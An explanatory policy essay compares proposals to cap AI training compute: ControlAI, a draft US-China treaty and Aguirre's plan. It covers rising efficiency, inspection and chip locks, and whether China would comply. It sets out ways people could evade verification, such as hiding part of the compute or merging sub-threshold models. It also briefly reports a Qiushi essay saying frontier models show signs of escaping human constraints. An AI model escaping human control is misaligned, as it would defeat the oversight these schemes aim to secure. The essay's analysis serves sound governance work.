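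The news worried people who support treaties. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad for agreements that rely on checking computation. *AI 2040*, for example, proposes making research public, assuming that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use it. If frontier models need less computation than the plan assumed, inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters too. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long.

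A calmer commenter in the same thread replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities take. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 had needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since then were about three times as efficient. If so, training a copy of Fable 5 would still take 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times ControlAI's licence threshold and a hundred times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Kaplan's disclosure therefore weakens the case for the American state laws more than the case for the campaigners' lower thresholds. But Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said many of the models had used much less than 10^26 FLOP, and outsiders cannot tell whether any used less than 10^25.

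Progress can also come in bursts. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR. The models' pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Bigger training runs also lower the loss, so these figures don't directly measure efficiency, and METR did not find as large an acceleration in the models' general abilities.

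gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the jump has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once. That would make the acceleration less ominous as a forecast. It would still be awkward for a regulator. A board that reviewed its thresholds in January 2026, using the average of the previous three years, would have been badly out of date by the summer.

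### Restricting research as well as hardware

ControlAI's main protection against more efficient methods is its ban on AIs improving AIs. Human researchers could still find such methods, as they did when efficiency was growing three- or sixfold annually. Scher and colleagues would go further and forbid people from doing research that advances general AI. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop AI from becoming more capable under a fixed limit on computation. They cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone cut the computation needed to about a seventh.

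They would enforce the restriction partly by monitoring researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, as they do with nuclear and chemical weapons. Medium-sized training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found a technique that was not on the list, it would be evidence of forbidden research.

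This would catch new methods that people used openly, but early experiments could stay hidden. The draft lets people own up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, without monitoring. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22, where monitoring is supposed to begin. A small group could test many ideas this way. Davidson's point about scale somewhat reduces this concern, since methods that work well only in large runs are hard to discover in small ones.

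A limit of 16 chips would not stay safe for long if efficiency kept improving. If efficiency tripled every year, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and below one chip after three to give the same protection. With sixfold yearly growth, it would have to fall below one chip within two years. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if research continued, but they doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

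How long a ban could last depends on how far research can be slowed. Suppose that building a superintelligence with today's methods would take 10^28 FLOP, though nobody knows the real figure, and that the law forbids anything above 10^24. The limit would hold until methods became ten thousand times more efficient, which would take about five years if efficiency grew sixfold a year and a little over eight if it grew threefold. For the limit to hold for the twenty years that *A Narrow Path* calls for, efficiency could grow by no more than about 58 per cent a year. The research restrictions and the shortage of chips would together have to keep growth far below its present rate for that whole period.

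### The limits and inspections compared

Three plans show the range of proposals from campaigners and their allies. The ControlAI column in the table combines the group's licensing briefs with the international bodies proposed in *A Narrow Path*.

| | ControlAI | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | Any run whose model would cross a red line | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Above 10^27 FLOP |
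| Permission or registration | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Registration above 10^25 FLOP |
| Limit on hardware | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | No more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites | Remote permission for clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |
| Limit on running AI | Regulator can order a shutdown | None for existing models | 10^20 FLOP/s |
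| Answer to better methods | Lower thresholds and a ban on AIs improving AIs | Limits on research and a list of approved techniques | Lower thresholds |
| Who checks | National regulators and an international commission | Inspectors and intelligence agencies, with the United States and China checking each other | Chips that report to national regulators and an international agency |
| How long | At least twenty years | Until superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps decades | Until countries agree to lift the cap |

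Aguirre's cap is a thousand times as high as the one in the draft treaty, but if better methods raised efficiency sixfold a year, they would make up that difference in less than four years. For a ban meant to last twenty years, the starting threshold matters less than what happens to research afterwards.

The draft treaty would have prevented DeepSeek from training its R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, though people could keep using existing copies. Its drafters admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, cost investors money and give up the United States' lead, and they describe their thresholds as guesses. Aguirre's higher cap would have allowed most of 2026's Claude models, which fall well below it. The commenter who estimated Fable 5's training compute also guessed that the run Anthropic has postponed until January will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If so, the cap would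 first affect Anthropic in 2027.

Scher and colleagues' draft settles two details that ControlAI's briefs leave open. Developers cannot lower their compute count by calculating with less precise numbers, because the draft uses whichever counting method gives the higher total. Splitting a large cluster among several buildings does not lower the count either, because the draft adds together chips that work on the same task, wherever they are.

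Verification in their scheme begins with finding the chips that already exist. Governments would trace sales, require owners to report their chips, look for unusual electricity use and send in inspectors. New chips are easier to track because few firms make them. Inspectors would stay at the monitored sites to check whether the chips are running old models or training new ones, until engineers can build tamper-resistant devices to do this. Under Aguirre's proposal, which relies more on the hardware, large clusters would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working and would report their use to an international agency. Such a lock could stop a training run without anyone entering the building, but only if the owner of the chips cannot remove it.

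Company records are a less intrusive way to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, so that outsiders can see how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. They think a determined cheat could defeat the basic version, but estimate that stronger auditing would limit the error to about 6 per cent.

An error of that size is tolerable for a slowdown but dangerous for a ban, which would also need the physical inspections. If a company had the equivalent of a million H100s and hid 6 per cent of their work, the hidden part would equal the work of 60,000 chips. At 40 per cent of top speed, that many chips would complete about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is more than most of 2026's Claude models needed.

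Another weakness of the draft treaty is that either the United States or China could block a stricter limit. They are the only initial members of the executive council that governs the agreement, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. If they disagreed about lowering a threshold, the old one would stay in force and protect less each year. The treaty could instead lower the threshold every year unless both governments agreed to stop, so that a deadlock would make the limit stricter.

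### Whether China would take part and comply

A ban without China would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

A red-team study, which looks for ways to break a plan, found that *A Narrow Path* depends on regulators who can resist political pressure, and that China's political system gives them little protection from it. In the study's scenario, a regulator starts out honest, then agrees to overlook a little underreporting, and ends up failing to notice, or helping to hide, a laboratory's progress towards superintelligence. The study's examples of weak regulatory independence include the failed attempts to create an independent electricity regulator in the early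 2000s and the financial company Ant Group's planned 2020 stock market flotation.

Local government in China is another weak point. Officials earn promotion through growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful local laboratory. Similarly, between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported air pollution emissions and switched off monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Companies could also evade the rules themselves by training several models below the threshold on chips bought through unofficial channels, passing an audit, and then merging the models into a stronger one.

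The study leaves open the possibility of China joining a treaty. It recommends asking regulators for competence and openness to inspection rather than independence, and points to China's civil nuclear industry, whose regulators answer to ministries led by the Communist Party yet accept treaty inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. International staff could equip and train local officials, and would see what was happening while doing so. Party committees inside Chinese companies might even help enforce the rules, if Beijing wanted them enforced.

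These criticisms apply more to *A Narrow Path* than to the draft by Scher and colleagues, which assumes that neither side trusts the other. The United States and China would each use inspectors and satellites to check the other's data centres, so a compliant regulator in Beijing could not hide a large site on its own. Small clusters and forbidden research would be harder for foreigners to find, and for those the treaty would still depend on each state policing its own companies.

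The hardest problem for the study's proposal is that governments keep treaties only while it suits them. China depends partly on foreign chips, which gives other countries some leverage, but that leverage shrinks as China's own chip industry improves. *A Narrow Path* does not address states that break away until its second stage, after countries have passed their own bans. The study proposes offering rewards from the start, such as access to advanced chips fitted with controls, senior roles in the shared laboratory, and a share of the profits from safe AI.

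China could gain from an agreement that stopped everyone from building superintelligence, because it is short of computing power and would no longer risk losing the race. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. China's shortage also makes an agreement less attractive to the US government.

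Chinese cheating would still be dangerous despite the gap. If the Tennessee site had the power of a million H100s, 7 per cent of its capacity would equal 70,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, these could complete 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. Other countries would have only that much warning if a government expelled the inspectors from such a site and began training. Scher and colleagues recognise this risk, but chose to keep existing chips so that people could go on using present AI. Destroying those chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning to a decade or more. *A Narrow Path* instead tries to gain time by limiting the speed of each data centre.

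The campaigners' fears appear to have reached the Chinese leadership. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing would dismiss the subject, but it is not an offer to negotiate, and a government that fears losing control of AI can still want to be the first to have it.

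The US government may be the bigger obstacle for now, as the red-team study suggested. The heads of the leading American AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord when they met Trump in September, and he also backed more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). ControlAI lobbies in Washington, but it does not brief legislators in China. Its method often requires legislators to take a public position against their own government, which few members of a one-party legislature could do.
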